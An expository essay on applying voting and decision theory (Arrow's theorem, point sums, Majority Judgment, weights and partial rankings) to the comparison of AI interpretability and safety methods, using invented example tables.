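Stegenga's pessimism applies less to ranking explanations of neural networks than to ranking whole safety methods. Explanations of neural networks are closer to statistical models than to theories about genes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express accuracy, co-explanation and unification as logarithms of probabilities, so these virtues have a common unit, and description length can supply a prior without researchers having to combine separate rankings by each virtue. Whole methods are much harder to compare, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi's three levels of marks give only an order.

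### Mixed scales

A realistic table will often contain some criteria that are measured in units and others that only rank the methods. Suppose a laboratory knows how many days each method takes but can only rank the methods by readability. It decides that better readability justifies spending up to twice as many days.

| Method | Readability | Cost in days |
|---|---|---|
| X | Best | 22.5 |
| Y | Middle | 15 |
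| Z | Worst | 10 |

The laboratory ranks method X above method Y because X is more readable and costs only 1.5 times as much. It ranks Y above method Z for the same reason. But X costs 2.25 times as much as Z, which is over the limit, so the laboratory ranks Z above X, and its rankings form a cycle.

Any limit t greater than 1 allows the same cycle for some choice of costs, because two acceptable steps can combine into an unacceptable one. The laboratory can't justify a higher cost for X over Z by saying that X's lead over Z in readability is larger than its lead over Y. An ordinal scale doesn't show the size of a lead, and the independence condition rules out using Y's position as a clue. The only consistent policies are to accept any increase in cost for better readability, or to accept none and use readability only to break ties. Either policy makes one of the two criteria a dictator.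 With several numerical criteria, the laboratory could avoid a dictator by multiplying them and using readability only to break ties, but readability would then have hardly any influence.

Hedden and Nebel find problems with both of the obvious ways to put mixed criteria on the same kind of scale. The laboratory could reduce the costs to a ranking, but that discards information. Or it could turn the readability ranking into numbers, for example by counting how many methods each one beats, as the average-rank rule does. The comparison between two methods can then depend on which other methods are included.

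Hedden and Nebel also discuss a general theorem by the mathematician Anna Khmelnitskaya. It applies when the criteria fall into two or more groups, each with an ordinal, interval or ratio scale, and nothing is comparable between groups. If scores can be any positive or negative number, a continuous rule must rank methods by one group alone when it meets weak Pareto, Sen's version of independence and the invariance condition, and ties methods with identical scores. Part of the proof uses the fact that all three types of scale permit multiplying a group's scores by a positive number. The groups therefore behave at best like criteria with separate ratio scales and negative scores, for which continuous rules already fail.

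The theorem doesn't cover absolute scales, and it relies on negative scores, so it doesn't rule out a ranking method for a laboratory that uses only costs, counts and error rates. In *Is Theory Choice Using Epistemic Virtues Possible?*, Patrick and Hodesdon give new proofs of Arrow's theorem for criteria on any combination of scales. They conclude that avoiding the impossibility would take implausibly fine distinctions between amounts of a virtue. That seems right for virtues such as unity, which nobody knows how to measure in any detail. But it is plausible to distinguish 10 days of work from 15, and multiplying scores works whenever every criterion has a ratio scale without negative scores. The disagreement is therefore largely about how many criteria can be measured as precisely as cost, rather than being as hard to measure as readability.

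Hedden and Nebel reject the invariance condition itself. A ranking should not depend on units, but the bare numbers given to a rule don't show whether the unit or the facts have changed. Cutting the work from 20 days to 20 hours saves time, whereas rewriting 20 days as 160 hours does not. Suppose circuit analysis is ten points more faithful than a probe and takes 20 days, while the probe takes 2. On separate ratio scales, the invariance condition and independence together require the same verdict if the times are 20 hours and 2 hours, because the ratio is still ten to one. Yet a laboratory that values a point of faithfulness at one eight-hour researcher-day should reject circuit analysis if it takes 18 extra days and choose it if it takes 18 extra hours.

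Hedden and Nebel propose giving the rule quantities such as "20 days" instead of the number 20. A rule can then refer to a particular amount, such as one day per point, and convert it whenever the unit changes. They consider other arguments for the invariance condition, such as the argument that tables related by such a change describe the same possibility, but find them much more contentious than the idea that units shouldn't matter. Without the condition, many rules meet Arrow's other requirements, including weighted sums with a stated exchange rate. This brings back Kuhn's problem, which for a weighted sum is how to choose the weights.

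Readability can enter such a sum too, but only if the laboratory says what each level is worth. It might give up two days to go from "poor" to "fair" and five more to go from "fair" to "good". Going from "poor" to "good" would then be worth seven days, so X, Y and Z would no longer form a cycle. The laboratory could not do this with a bare ranking, which has no levels to value. Boyer-Kassem treats verbal grades as richer information than rankings even when nobody can say how far apart the grades are.

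## Grading every criterion on one verbal scale

A grade such as "good" or "poor" contains information that a rank leaves out. The simplest of three methods may still be hard to understand, and the second simplest may be almost as simple or much more complicated. Grades are also easier to assign than numbers. "Good" is above "fair" and "fair" is above "poor", but the grader doesn't have to decide whether those two steps are equal.

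Suppose the laboratory with the invented table of three methods sets these boundaries:

| Grade | Faithfulness | Simplicity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 75 or more | 7 or more | Up to 3 days |
| Fair | 55 to 74 | 4 to 6 | 4 to 10 days |
| Poor | Below 55 | Below 4 | More than 10 days |

The methods then have these grades:

| Method | Faithfulness | Simplicity | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit analysis | Good | Fair | Poor |
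| Probe | Fair | Poor | Good |
| SAE | Fair | Good | Fair |

The three methods tied on average rank, but the SAE comes out ahead on grades, with one "good" and two "fairs", while each of the others has a "good", a "fair" and a "poor". This conclusion assumes that "good" on simplicity is the same level as "good" on faithfulness, and likewise for the other grades. Without that assumption, the grades on each criterion are only a ranking with ties, and Arrow's theorem applies again.

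### Adding up verdicts

In *Evaluating competing theories via a common language of qualitative verdicts*, Gaertner and Wüthrich (2015) propose that a scientist give each theory one of five verdicts on each criterion: very high, high, satisfactory, just sufficient or insufficient. The verdicts are worth 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and the theory with the highest total ranks first. A scientist who thinks one criterion matters more can split it into two, so that it counts twice.

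Gaertner and Wüthrich argue that the purpose of the research makes the verdicts comparable. An engineer who wants to build a more efficient engine can ask whether a theory is accurate enough for that job and whether it is simple enough. The standards can differ. High accuracy might mean matching the data to a certain number of decimal places, and high simplicity might mean that the main equation has an exact solution. But they argue that "sufficient means sufficient", so a verdict of sufficient accuracy counts the same as a verdict of sufficient simplicity.

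Like other sums of scores on a common scale, the total meets Arrow's conditions. It would not if the scientist graded on a curve, reserving "very high" for the best theory in the comparison.

Point sums also treat every step on the scale as equal. Gaertner and Wüthrich cite a theorem that a rule is a point sum exactly when it respects dominance and lets opposite gaps cancel. Suppose theory A is two grades above theory B on simplicity and one grade below it on accuracy. The rule must rank them as if A were one grade above B on simplicity and level with it on accuracy. A laboratory could reasonably reject this, because going from "insufficient" to "just sufficient" may matter far more than going from "high" to "very high".

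The number of grades can also change the result. Gaertner and Wüthrich imagine two scientists, Anna and Peter, who agree that theory T1 is better on one criterion and T2 is better on two. Anna uses three grades, "high" (3 points), "sufficient" (2) and "insufficient" (1). She grades T1 "high" on its better criterion and T2 "sufficient" on its two, and grades both theories "insufficient" elsewhere, so they tie with 5 points each. Peter uses only "high" (2 points) and "insufficient" (1). He grades T2 "high" on the two criteria where it is better, and T2 wins by 5 to 4.

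### The case for Majority Judgment

Boyer-Kassem objects that the points in such a sum mean nothing beyond what someone has stipulated, and that one mistaken grade always changes a theory's total. He recommends Majority Judgment, a rule that Michel Balinski and Rida Laraki, two specialists in voting theory, developed for ranking wines and political candidates. He argues for it from eight axioms:

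- **Grades:** the rule takes grades as input, not rankings.
- **Unrestricted domain, completeness and transitivity:** these are Arrow's requirements, with grades as input.
- **Anonymity:** listing the criteria in a different order, along with their weights, changes nothing.
- **Neutrality:** listing the theories in a different order changes nothing.
- **Monotonicity:** if A ranks at least level with B and one of A's grades rises, A ranks strictly above B.
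- **Independence:** adding or removing a third theory never changes the order of two others.

Infinitely many rules satisfy all eight, including point sums with any increasing set of numbers.

Anonymity is a strong restriction when the input consists of grades. Suppose method X is good on faithfulness and poor on cost, method Y is the reverse, and they have the same grades on everything else. Swapping faithfulness and cost gives X's grades to Y and Y's grades to X. If the criteria have equal weights, this swap makes no difference under anonymity. Under neutrality, only the grades matter, not the methods' names, so X and Y must tie. A rule that satisfies both axioms can use how many of each grade a method received, but not which criterion each grade came from.

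Boyer-Kassem adds a ninth axiom, error-proofness, to narrow the set of possible rules. Suppose theory A ranks at least as high as theory B overall, but B has the higher grade for simplicity. A scientist who exaggerates that difference, by mistake or out of bias, should not be able to raise B's overall standing or lower A's. No rule satisfies this together with the other eight axioms, so Boyer-Kassem requires it only for polarized pairs, in which one theory's grades are higher on the criteria where the other's are lower. Adapting a theorem by Balinski and Laraki, he concludes that Majority Judgment is the only rule that satisfies this weaker axiom and the other eight.

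With equal weights, the rule works as follows:

1. List each theory's grades from best to worst.
2. Find the median, which is the middle grade. The theory with the higher median ranks first.
3. If the medians are equal, compare the two grades on either side of the middle, and keep moving outwards until the theories differ.
4. If one theory's pair of grades is higher, that theory wins. If one pair has both the higher top grade and the lower bottom grade, the theory with the closer pair wins.

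With an even number of criteria, the comparison starts from the middle pair. No step adds or subtracts grades. Even "closer" in the last step depends only on the order of the grades, because one pair lies inside the range of the other.

### Ptolemy against Copernicus

Boyer-Kassem applies the rule to an astronomer comparing two theories around 1600. Following Kuhn, he supposes that the theories were equally accurate, and that Copernicus's needed less mathematics to explain the main features of planetary motion but conflicted with the accepted physics.

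| Theory | Accuracy | Simplicity | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | Good | Fair | Good |
| Copernicus | Good | Very good | Bad |

Ptolemy and Copernicus both have a median grade of "good". Ptolemy's other two grades are "good" and "fair", and Copernicus's are "very good" and "bad". Neither pair is higher in both grades, but Ptolemy's grades are closer together, so Ptolemy wins.

If simplicity counts double, Ptolemy has two "goods" and two "fairs", while Copernicus has two "very goods", a "good" and a "bad". The middle two grades are now "good" and "fair" for Ptolemy and "very good" and "good" for Copernicus, so Copernicus wins. Boyer-Kassem doesn't say which weight is right, which he sees as consistent with Kuhn's view that rational scientists may choose differently.

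Adding up points would make the original result depend on how many points each grade is worth. If the grades are equally spaced, the two theories tie. Boyer-Kassem mentions a scale on which "excellent" is worth 10, "very good" 7 and "good" 5. Ptolemy then wins by 13 to 12 if "fair" is worth 3 and "bad" 0, but Copernicus wins by the same score if they are worth 2 and 1.

Majority Judgment avoids these numbers, but its basis for ranking Ptolemy higher is not strong. Similar grades from different voters show that the voters agree about a candidate, but similar grades on different criteria show only that a theory is evenly good, which an astronomer may have no reason to value.

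The example also shows a gap in the argument from error-proofness. The two theories are a polarized pair, and simplicity favours Copernicus. Suppose the astronomer mistakenly lowers Ptolemy's simplicity from "fair" to "bad". Ptolemy now has "good", "good" and "bad" against Copernicus's "very good", "good" and "bad", so Copernicus wins. The ninth axiom should make this kind of error harmless. But the theorem excludes ties, which are rare when thousands of people vote but common with three criteria. A laboratory with a short list of criteria therefore can't rely on the theorem as proof that Majority Judgment is the only suitable rule.

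### Several graders

If a panel of scientists grades the theories, someone has to combine the grades across both scientists and criteria, and the order of these two steps can matter. In Boyer-Kassem's example, three scientists grade two theories on three criteria, using only "good" (G) and "fair" (F):

| | Theory A: scientists 1, 2, 3 | Median for A | Theory B: scientists 1, 2, 3 | Median for B |
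|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | G, G, F | G | G, G, F | G |
| Criterion 2 | G, F, F | F | G, F, G | G |
| Criterion 3 | F, G, F | F | F, F, F | F |
| Median for each scientist | G, G, F | | G, F, F | |

If each scientist first reaches an overall grade, A gets two "goods" and a "fair", and B gets one "good" and two "fairs", so A wins. If the panel first agrees on a grade for each criterion, the totals are reversed and B wins. Pooling each theory's nine grades produces a tie, because both have four "goods" and five "fairs". Averages with equal weights come out the same in either order.

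Boyer-Kassem recommends starting with each scientist's overall grade, because scientists may understand a word such as "simplicity" differently. Starting with the criteria requires shared definitions, like those that funding agencies give their reviewers, but it gives the group a verdict on each criterion, which it can use to justify its choice. A laboratory that publishes its score table needs those verdicts anyway, so it has good reason to write shared definitions and start with the criteria. It should choose the order before anyone grades, because someone who chose it afterwards could determine which method wins.

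### What the median leaves out

Majority Judgment chooses the candidate with the best median grade. In *The strange “Majority Judgment”*, Laslier (2018) explains that this means setting aside, for each candidate, the half of the voters who like that candidate least and using the lowest grade among the rest. Laslier considers this undemocratic. Criteria, unlike voters, have no right to be heard, so the objection doesn't carry over directly, but a laboratory presumably had a reason to include each criterion. Under Majority Judgment, a method with three "goods" and two "poors" ranks above a method with two "goods" and three "fairs", however serious the two failures are.

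The median can also overrule an almost unanimous majority. Laslier's example has 101 voters, but it works just as well with 101 criteria:

| Number of criteria | Score of A (out of 20) | Score of B (out of 20) |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 11 |
| 50 | 9 | 0 |
| 1 | 9 | 10 |

A is better than B on 100 criteria, by at least nine points on each, and B is better on one, by a single point. B still wins, because its median is 10 and A's is 9. One objection to ordinary majority rule is that a majority with a slight preference can defeat a minority with a strong one. That objection can't justify B's win, because most of the criteria strongly favor A.

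A method could also lose first place because a laboratory added criteria on which it was better than its rival. In another of Laslier's examples, nine friends use Majority Judgment to choose between two restaurants, and A wins. Two more friends arrive, and both grade A "excellent" and B "very good". Their grades raise B's median from "acceptable" to "good" but leave A's at "quite good", a lower grade on this scale, so B now wins even though both newcomers prefer A. Balinski and Laraki (2020), in *Majority Judgment vs. Approval Voting*, prove that this cannot happen with only three grades. But even with three grades, adding criteria on which two methods have equal grades can reverse their order.

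The ranking also depends on where the laboratory sets the boundaries between grades. In its table, the SAE comes first under Majority Judgment. If the laboratory lowers the boundary for "good" faithfulness from 75 to 70, the probe's faithfulness grade rises to "good". The probe then has two "goods" and a "poor", so its median rises from "fair" to "good" and it takes first place without any new test. Under a point sum, the same change would only move the probe from one point behind the SAE to level with it.

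*Improving Kuhn's Account of Theory Choice with Ordinal Epistemic Scales* (Boyer-Kassem, 2025) mentions a refinement that could soften this effect by letting graders split a grade, for example into 80% "very good" and 20% "fair". A laboratory could do this when a score is close to a boundary.

### Three rules for the explanatory virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi mark clustering, SAEs, circuits and compact proofs on a single three-level scale, so a laboratory could use their marks to try dominance, point sums and the median. Four virtues are enough to start with. The marks for causal mechanisms, falsifiability and general laws come from their table, and those for accuracy are based on their comment that the methods they studied generally optimise for it.

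| Virtue | Clustering | SAEs | Circuits | Compact proofs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Well | Well | Well | Well |
| Causal-mechanistic | Poorly | Moderately | Well | Well |
| Falsifiable | Well | Well | Well | Well |
| Nomological | Poorly | Poorly | Poorly | Moderately |
| Points (3, 2 or 1 per virtue) | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |

On these virtues, compact proofs dominate circuits, circuits dominate SAEs, and SAEs dominate clustering. Dominance alone therefore gives a full ranking, and the point sum and Majority Judgment give the same one. Compact proofs also stay first if simplicity is added, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi write that they directly optimise for it, which earns the top mark.

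The agreement ends with co-explanation, the virtue of explaining several observations together. Ayonrinde and Jaburi credit SAEs with some of it but judge circuits poor at it, because researchers mostly study each circuit separately. By their rubric, these comments correspond to "moderately" and "poorly". SAEs are now better than circuits on co-explanation and worse on causal mechanisms, so neither dominates. The other rules give these results:

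| Virtues included | Points for SAEs and circuits | Median for SAEs | Median for circuits | First by median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal-mechanistic, nomological, co-explanation | 5 and 5 | Moderately | Poorly | SAEs |
| The same three, accuracy and falsifiability | 11 and 11 | Moderately | Well | Circuits |

SAEs and circuits both get top marks for accuracy and falsifiability, yet including those two virtues reverses their order by median. The extra top marks shift the middle of each list upwards, which leaves the median for SAEs at "moderately" but raises the median for circuits from "poorly" to "well". Someone who wanted circuits to rank higher could therefore add virtues that every method has.

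The point totals tie either way, but only because the steps are equal. If "well" were worth 4 points instead of 3, circuits would be one point ahead. SAEs would be ahead if the step from "poorly" to "moderately" counted for more than the step from "moderately" to "well". Ayonrinde and Jaburi's rubric doesn't define the size of either step.

Their verdict on compact proofs needs none of this. They call the method promising because it takes many of the virtues into account, which doesn't require comparing it with other methods. A laboratory could claim that compact proofs do better than the other three methods on accuracy, causal mechanisms, falsifiability, general laws and simplicity without a rule for aggregating those five virtues, because dominance is enough. Dominance on all fourteen virtues would also require that no other method has a higher mark on any of the remaining nine.

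Compact proofs could easily lose their dominance if the laboratory added a practical criterion, such as how well each method copes with large models. Compact proofs currently do badly on that criterion, so any method with a better mark there would no longer be dominated. But the median for compact proofs over the five virtues and the new criterion would still be "well", so a laboratory that looked only at medians could choose a method that it couldn't use on its own models.

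### What a rubric must specify

Gaertner and Wüthrich set three requirements for a list of verdicts. The verdicts must use evaluative words, so that the grader has to justify them. They must also have an obvious order and make sense for every criterion.

The evaluative words in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's rubric have an obvious order, but its levels do not clearly match across virtues. A method is rated moderate on simplicity if it uses a weak measure, such as the number of entities, and moderate on fruitfulness if it rewards explanations for predicting new data of the same kind as the old. The rubric works well for its purpose of showing which virtues each method neglects, but adding up its marks or taking their median assumes that the same level is an equal achievement on every virtue, which nothing in the rubric shows.

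Falsifiability has no middle level in their rubric. Gaertner and Wüthrich similarly allow only two verdicts on consistency, "very high" and "insufficient". In their point sum, a theory therefore loses four points for a single contradiction, while theories might rarely differ by more than one point on simplicity. A yes-or-no criterion can thus dominate a total even if nobody meant to give it more weight. If the criterion is essential, the laboratory can reject methods that fail it before grading starts. Otherwise, the laboratory has to decide which grades "yes" and "no" deserve.

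To make grades comparable, a rubric should first state what decision the grades will inform and what each grade means for that decision. Suppose the laboratory is choosing a method for checking each new version of a model before release. "Good" could mean that the method meets the need without extra help, "fair" that it does so only with a second method or more staff, and "poor" that it can't meet the need even then. The boundaries on each criterion should follow from these meanings. If the laboratory usually has three days between finishing a model and releasing it, three days would be a sensible limit for "good" on time. To set the boundary for faithfulness at 75 rather than 70, the laboratory would need evidence that explanations scoring between 70 and 75 had led people to wrong conclusions too often.

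The laboratory should also fix the number of grades and the boundaries between them before it sees the results, since either can change the winner. It can check the rubric by imagining one method that is good on faithfulness and poor on cost, and another that is the reverse. With equal weights, the two methods tie under both point sums and Majority Judgment if their other grades match. If the laboratory clearly prefers one, either "good" does not mean the same thing on both criteria, or the criteria should not have equal weights.

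## Weights, priorities and partial rankings

A laboratory that can compare scores or grades across criteria can rank methods and still meet Arrow's conditions. It then has to decide how much each criterion should count, which it can't work out from the scores alone. Okasha concludes that scientists who escape Arrow's problem then face Kuhn's, which is that many rules are acceptable and there is no neutral way to choose between them.

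Economists also have too many rules for combining people's welfare. They have sometimes added requirements until only one rule was left, such as adding up everyone's welfare or giving priority to the worst-off person. Okasha doubts that the same requirements would be defensible for scientific criteria. One of them is usually equal treatment, which criteria, unlike people, can't claim.

Kuhn saw some advantage in having no single rule for choosing between theories. As *Convergence on the Kuhnian view of theory choice* recounts, he thought that adopting a new theory was risky and that a scientific community spreads the risk when its members choose differently. Similarly, if every laboratory doing safety research used the same weights, they might all rely on one method and miss the same problems. But each laboratory still needs some way to decide.

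### Strict priority and pass marks

A laboratory doesn't need weights if one criterion always takes priority and the others only break ties. This is called lexical priority, because it works like the order of words in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters match. The empiricist version puts fit with the data first. Okasha cites the philosopher Ernan McMullin for this version, who held that accuracy is an end in itself, while the other virtues matter only as signs of accuracy. A more extreme empiricist would not use the other virtues even to break ties.

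Okasha's main objection was that data contain noise, and even modest noise can decide the order. Suppose one method has a true faithfulness of 80 and another 79, and each measurement has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 3 points. The worse method will score higher, and so come first, about 41% of the time.

McMullin's premise also gives empiricists a reason to consider simplicity even when there is no tie. The philosophers Malcolm Forster and Elliott Sober have pointed out that simpler statistical models tend to fit future data better. If simplicity is a sign of accuracy, it should sometimes outweigh a slightly better fit to the data already collected.

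An obvious repair is to treat small differences as ties, but this can produce a cycle. Suppose a laboratory ignores differences in faithfulness of less than five points and then chooses the cheaper method:

| Method | Faithfulness | Cost in days |
|---|---|---|
| P | 80 | 20 |
| Q | 76 | 10 |
| R | 72 | 5 |

Q beats P because it is cheaper and nearly as faithful, and R beats Q for the same reason. But P scores eight points higher than R on faithfulness, so P beats R. Sorting the scores into fixed bands, such as 75 to 79 and 80 to 84, would remove this cycle, but the laboratory would then treat 75 and 79 as equal while separating 79 from 80.

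A pass mark is a milder kind of priority. The laboratory rejects any method below the mark, however good it is otherwise, but gives no credit for exceeding it. The laboratory doesn't have to put the criteria in order, because the same methods pass whichever mark it applies first. Pass marks work best where there is a real threshold, such as a release date. However, they may leave no methods or several, and they don't rank the methods that pass, even when one dominates another.

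### How weights decide the winner

To rank the survivors, a laboratory can use a weighted sum. Suppose three methods have these invented scores on two criteria, and the laboratory has already put both criteria on a shared scale, since weights mean nothing without one:

| Method | Criterion 1 | Criterion 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.30 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.70 | 0.45 |

If criterion 1 has weight w and criterion 2 has weight 1 − w, the totals are:

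A: 0.9w + 0.3(1 − w) = 0.3 + 0.6w
B: 0.6w + 0.7(1 − w) = 0.7 − 0.1w
C: 0.7w + 0.45(1 − w) = 0.45 + 0.25w

A beats B when 0.7w is more than 0.4, which means when w is more than 4/7, or about 57%. Comparing the other pairs in the same way gives the full ranking for every weight:

| Weight on criterion 1 | Ranking |
|---|---|
| Below 3/7 | B, C, A |
| Between 3/7 and 4/7 | B, A, C |
| Between 4/7 and 5/7 | A, B, C |
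| Above 5/7 | A, C, B |

C never ranks first, whatever the weights, even though neither A nor B dominates it. C is better than A on criterion 2 and better than B on criterion 1. But a laboratory that used A for half its work and B for the other half would average 0.75 on criterion 1 and 0.50 on criterion 2, which is better than C on both. For any choice of weights, either A or B scores at least as high as that average, and therefore higher than C.

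C could still be the right choice if the laboratory needs at least 0.65 on criterion 1 and 0.40 on criterion 2 every time it uses a method, because only C meets both minimums. A weighted sum instead assumes that a high score on one criterion can make up for any shortfall on the other.

Two laboratories that set w, the weight on criterion 1, at 0.55 and 0.60 would have almost the same priorities but get different winners. Publishing the weight at which the winner changes is therefore more informative than publishing the winner. Readers who know that A wins if criterion 1 has more than 57% of the weight can apply their own priorities and see whether a small change in them would affect the result.

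### What can justify a weight

Parnell and Trainor (2009) write that a criterion's weight depends on both its importance and the range of its scores, and that many analysts consider only importance. Cost, for example, may be very important in general and still hardly matter if all the candidates cost nearly the same.

Swing weighting takes into account the range of scores on each criterion. The British government's *Use of Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis in options appraisal of economic cases* recommends it for exploring trade-offs with experts and decision makers, and for testing how robust a choice is. The laboratory imagines a safety method with the worst score on every criterion. It decides which single criterion would be most valuable to raise from the worst score to the best, and gives that improvement 100 points. It then gives the other improvements points relative to that one.

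In the original table of circuit analysis, the probe and the SAE, faithfulness ranges from 60 to 80, simplicity from 3 to 8 and cost from 20 days down to 2. Suppose the laboratory gives 100 points for the full improvement in faithfulness, 80 for cost and 20 for simplicity, and that equal steps within a criterion are equally valuable. Each one-unit gain in faithfulness then adds 5 points to a method's score and each day saved adds about 4.4, so the laboratory would accept up to 1.125 more days of work for each extra unit of faithfulness. The probe ranks first with 130 points, followed by circuit analysis with 112 and the SAE with about 87.

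Suppose someone adds a fourth method that takes 92 days and has middling scores for faithfulness and simplicity. The difference between the lowest and highest costs grows from 18 days to 90. If the laboratory keeps 80 points for cost because it considers cost as important as before, each day becomes worth only a fifth as much. Circuit analysis moves into first place with 176 points, while the probe stays at 130. If the laboratory asks the swing question again, it should value the larger saving at 400 points. The probe then leads circuit analysis by 450 to 432, the same 18-point gap as before.

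Swing weighting helps people express their priorities consistently, but it doesn't show that the priorities are wise. Evidence can sometimes show this when the criteria matter only as means to one goal. McMullin's view of the scientific virtues has this structure, and so does Akaike's rule, which derives its penalty for extra parameters from the goal of predicting new data.

For a safety laboratory, the goal might be catching a dangerous model. It could train a set of test models, make some of them hide dangerous behaviour, and record what share of those each of twenty methods exposes. It could then fit the equation

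catch rate = a + b₁ × (criterion 1) + b₂ × (criterion 2).

If the estimates were b₁ = 0.6 and b₂ = 0.3, criterion 1 would get two-thirds of the weight. The equation would predict that A catches six percentage points more of the dangerous models than B.

The weights are for new methods that the laboratory hasn't yet tried on the test models. It can rank the twenty methods in this experiment directly by how many dangerous models they caught. Weights estimated from only twenty methods would be rough. If the data fitted b₁ = b₂ = 0.45 almost as well, B would be predicted to lead by 4.5 points, so the laboratory would not know which method to prefer. The weights could also be wrong for real dangerous models if these differ from the test models.

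This approach doesn't provide a weight for cost, so someone still has to decide how many researcher-days a higher catch rate is worth. A lower cost may let the laboratory run a method more often, but it doesn't make the method better at catching dangerous models.

### Criteria that count twice

The choice of criteria can set the weights without anyone noticing. With equal weights on the two criteria above, B comes first with 0.65, followed by A with 0.60 and C with 0.575. Suppose the laboratory adds a third criterion that measures almost the same thing as criterion 1 and gives nearly identical scores. With equal weights on all three, A comes first with about 0.70, and B drops to 0.63. The laboratory has learned almost nothing new about the methods, but two-thirds of the weight is now on what criterion 1 measures.

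The same thing happens if a laboratory splits an ambiguous criterion in two, as Okasha suggests for simplicity, and then weights all the criteria equally. Gaertner and Wüthrich split criteria deliberately to produce this effect, so it is a problem only when unintended.

A laboratory can weight groups of criteria before it weights the metrics within each group. It might give half the weight to faithfulness and half to cost, and then divide the first half among three faithfulness metrics. Adding a fourth metric would then change how the laboratory measures faithfulness without changing how much faithfulness counts.

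Two criteria can be strongly correlated without being duplicates. Methods that need a lot of researchers' time may also need a lot of computing, but the laboratory has to pay for both. Zhu and colleagues' benchmark index lowers the weight of a criterion that overlaps with others in the data, which would be a mistake here. A better test is whether the laboratory would still care about one criterion if the methods were equal on the other. If two methods took the same amount of researchers' time, it would still prefer to spend less on computing. If they scored the same on one faithfulness metric, it probably wouldn't care about a second, except as a check on errors in the first.

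### Leaving some pairs unordered

A laboratory that can't justify exact weights can publish a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of methods unordered. The most cautious version ranks one method above another only when the first is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This rule never produces a cycle, and adding a method never changes the order of two others. It meets all of Arrow's conditions except the requirement to order every pair.

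But dominance often ranks very few pairs of methods. If n criteria rank two methods independently and at random, without ties, the chance that one dominates the other is 2 in 2ⁿ. That is 1 in 4 with three criteria and 1 in 128 with eight, the number of metrics in SAEBench. Real criteria usually overlap, which makes dominance more common, but a method still can't dominate another that beats it on even one criterion by a tiny margin.

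The laboratory can order more pairs if it can at least agree on a range of reasonable weights. It then ranks one method above another only if that method has the higher total at every weight in the range. For a weighted sum of two criteria, it only has to check the two ends of the range, because each total changes in a straight line between them. These are the results for A, B and C:

| Weight on criterion 1 | Pairs in a settled order | Pairs left open |
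|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0 to 1 | None | All three |
| At least 0.5 | A above C | A and B, B and C |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | A above C, B above C | A and B |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | A above B, A above C | B and C |

In the last row, the laboratory knows which method is best even though it has no full ranking. In the third row, it knows it can drop C.

People with different priorities can use the same approach to find out where they agree. The two laboratories disagreed about circuit analysis and the probe because one valued a point of faithfulness at one researcher-day and the other at four. But the SAE comes last at every exchange rate from one day to four, so both laboratories can drop it without settling their disagreement.

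No other method dominates A, B or C, but only A and B win at some weight. A laboratory can safely discard C if it is sure that a weighted sum expresses its priorities, but it should keep C if it might also need a minimum score on each criterion.

### Partial rankings of optimizers

Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, applied dominance to optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network's weights during training. They compared plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and two enhancements of it, momentum and Adam. Each optimizer had two scores on each of eight training problems: the lowest error it reached in a fixed time, and the time it took to reach a given error. If one optimizer was better on the first score and another on the second, they left the pair unordered.

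This gave eight partial rankings, one per problem. Rodemann and Blocher measured how typical each partial ranking was of the whole collection, instead of taking the usual next step of merging them into one ranking. Arrow's theorem would apply again to such a merger, with problems in place of criteria.

Their measure, depth, is based on whether one ranking lies between others. A partial ranking lies between a group of others if it includes every comparison they all share and only comparisons that appear in at least one of them. For example, a ranking that puts both momentum and Adam above SGD lies between one that only puts momentum above SGD and one that only puts Adam above SGD. The depth of a ranking is the weighted share of certain small groups of rankings that it lies between, so a high depth means that the rest of the data support it well.

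The most typical ranking had a depth of 0.65. The least typical had a depth of 0.29 and came from training an LSTM, an older type of language model, on Tolstoy's *War and Peace*. On that problem, plain SGD beat both of its enhancements. An average over all eight problems could have hidden this exception. Rodemann and Blocher suggest that the ranking is atypical because the other seven problems use more modern networks. A benchmark's designers could drop the problem if they only care about modern networks, or keep it if they want variety.

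With only two scores and three optimizers, dominance had a good chance of ordering many pairs. Rodemann and Blocher also applied their framework to eleven optimizers on 24 problems and to seven evolutionary algorithms on 13. None of these were safety methods, but the approach would suit a laboratory that tests the same safety methods on many models. If the laboratory found that probes dominate SAEs on most models, for instance, it could then examine the models where they don't. In later work on language-model benchmarks, Gordienko and colleagues also report a shortlist instead of a full ranking when majorities conflict.

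### Tied, incomparable or on a par

Two unordered methods are not necessarily tied. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) discusses an argument for this, which she calls the small-improvement argument. She imagines someone choosing between careers as a lawyer and as a philosopher, where neither seems better. If the two were equally good, adding $1,000 to the lawyer's salary would make the legal career better. But for most people, the extra money would not settle the choice. So the two careers are not equally good, even though neither is better.

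The same thing happens to A and B when the weight on criterion 1 can be anything from 0.5 to 0.7. Suppose a new version of B scores 0.01 more on both criteria. It dominates the old version, but it still beats A at a weight of 0.5 and loses at 0.7. A leaderboard that listed A and the old B as tied would have to put the new B above A, even though A wins at a weight of 0.7.

Philosophers disagree about what it means for two options to be unordered in this way. One view is that people don't know which is better. Chang thinks this can't explain every case. Someone who has tasted a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea may find that neither tastes better to her, and that a slightly more fragrant tea still wouldn't taste better than the coffee. She doesn't seem to be missing any fact about her own taste.

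Others say that "better" is vague, like "bald". Some people are neither clearly bald nor clearly not bald, even if we know exactly how many hairs they have. *The small improvement argument* (2008) contends that Chang's cases could be vague in this way, since the argument doesn't distinguish options that can't be compared from options for which "better" is vague. Chang acknowledges that her reasoning can look like the old puzzle in which removing one hair at a time never makes anyone bald, but tries to show that it is different.

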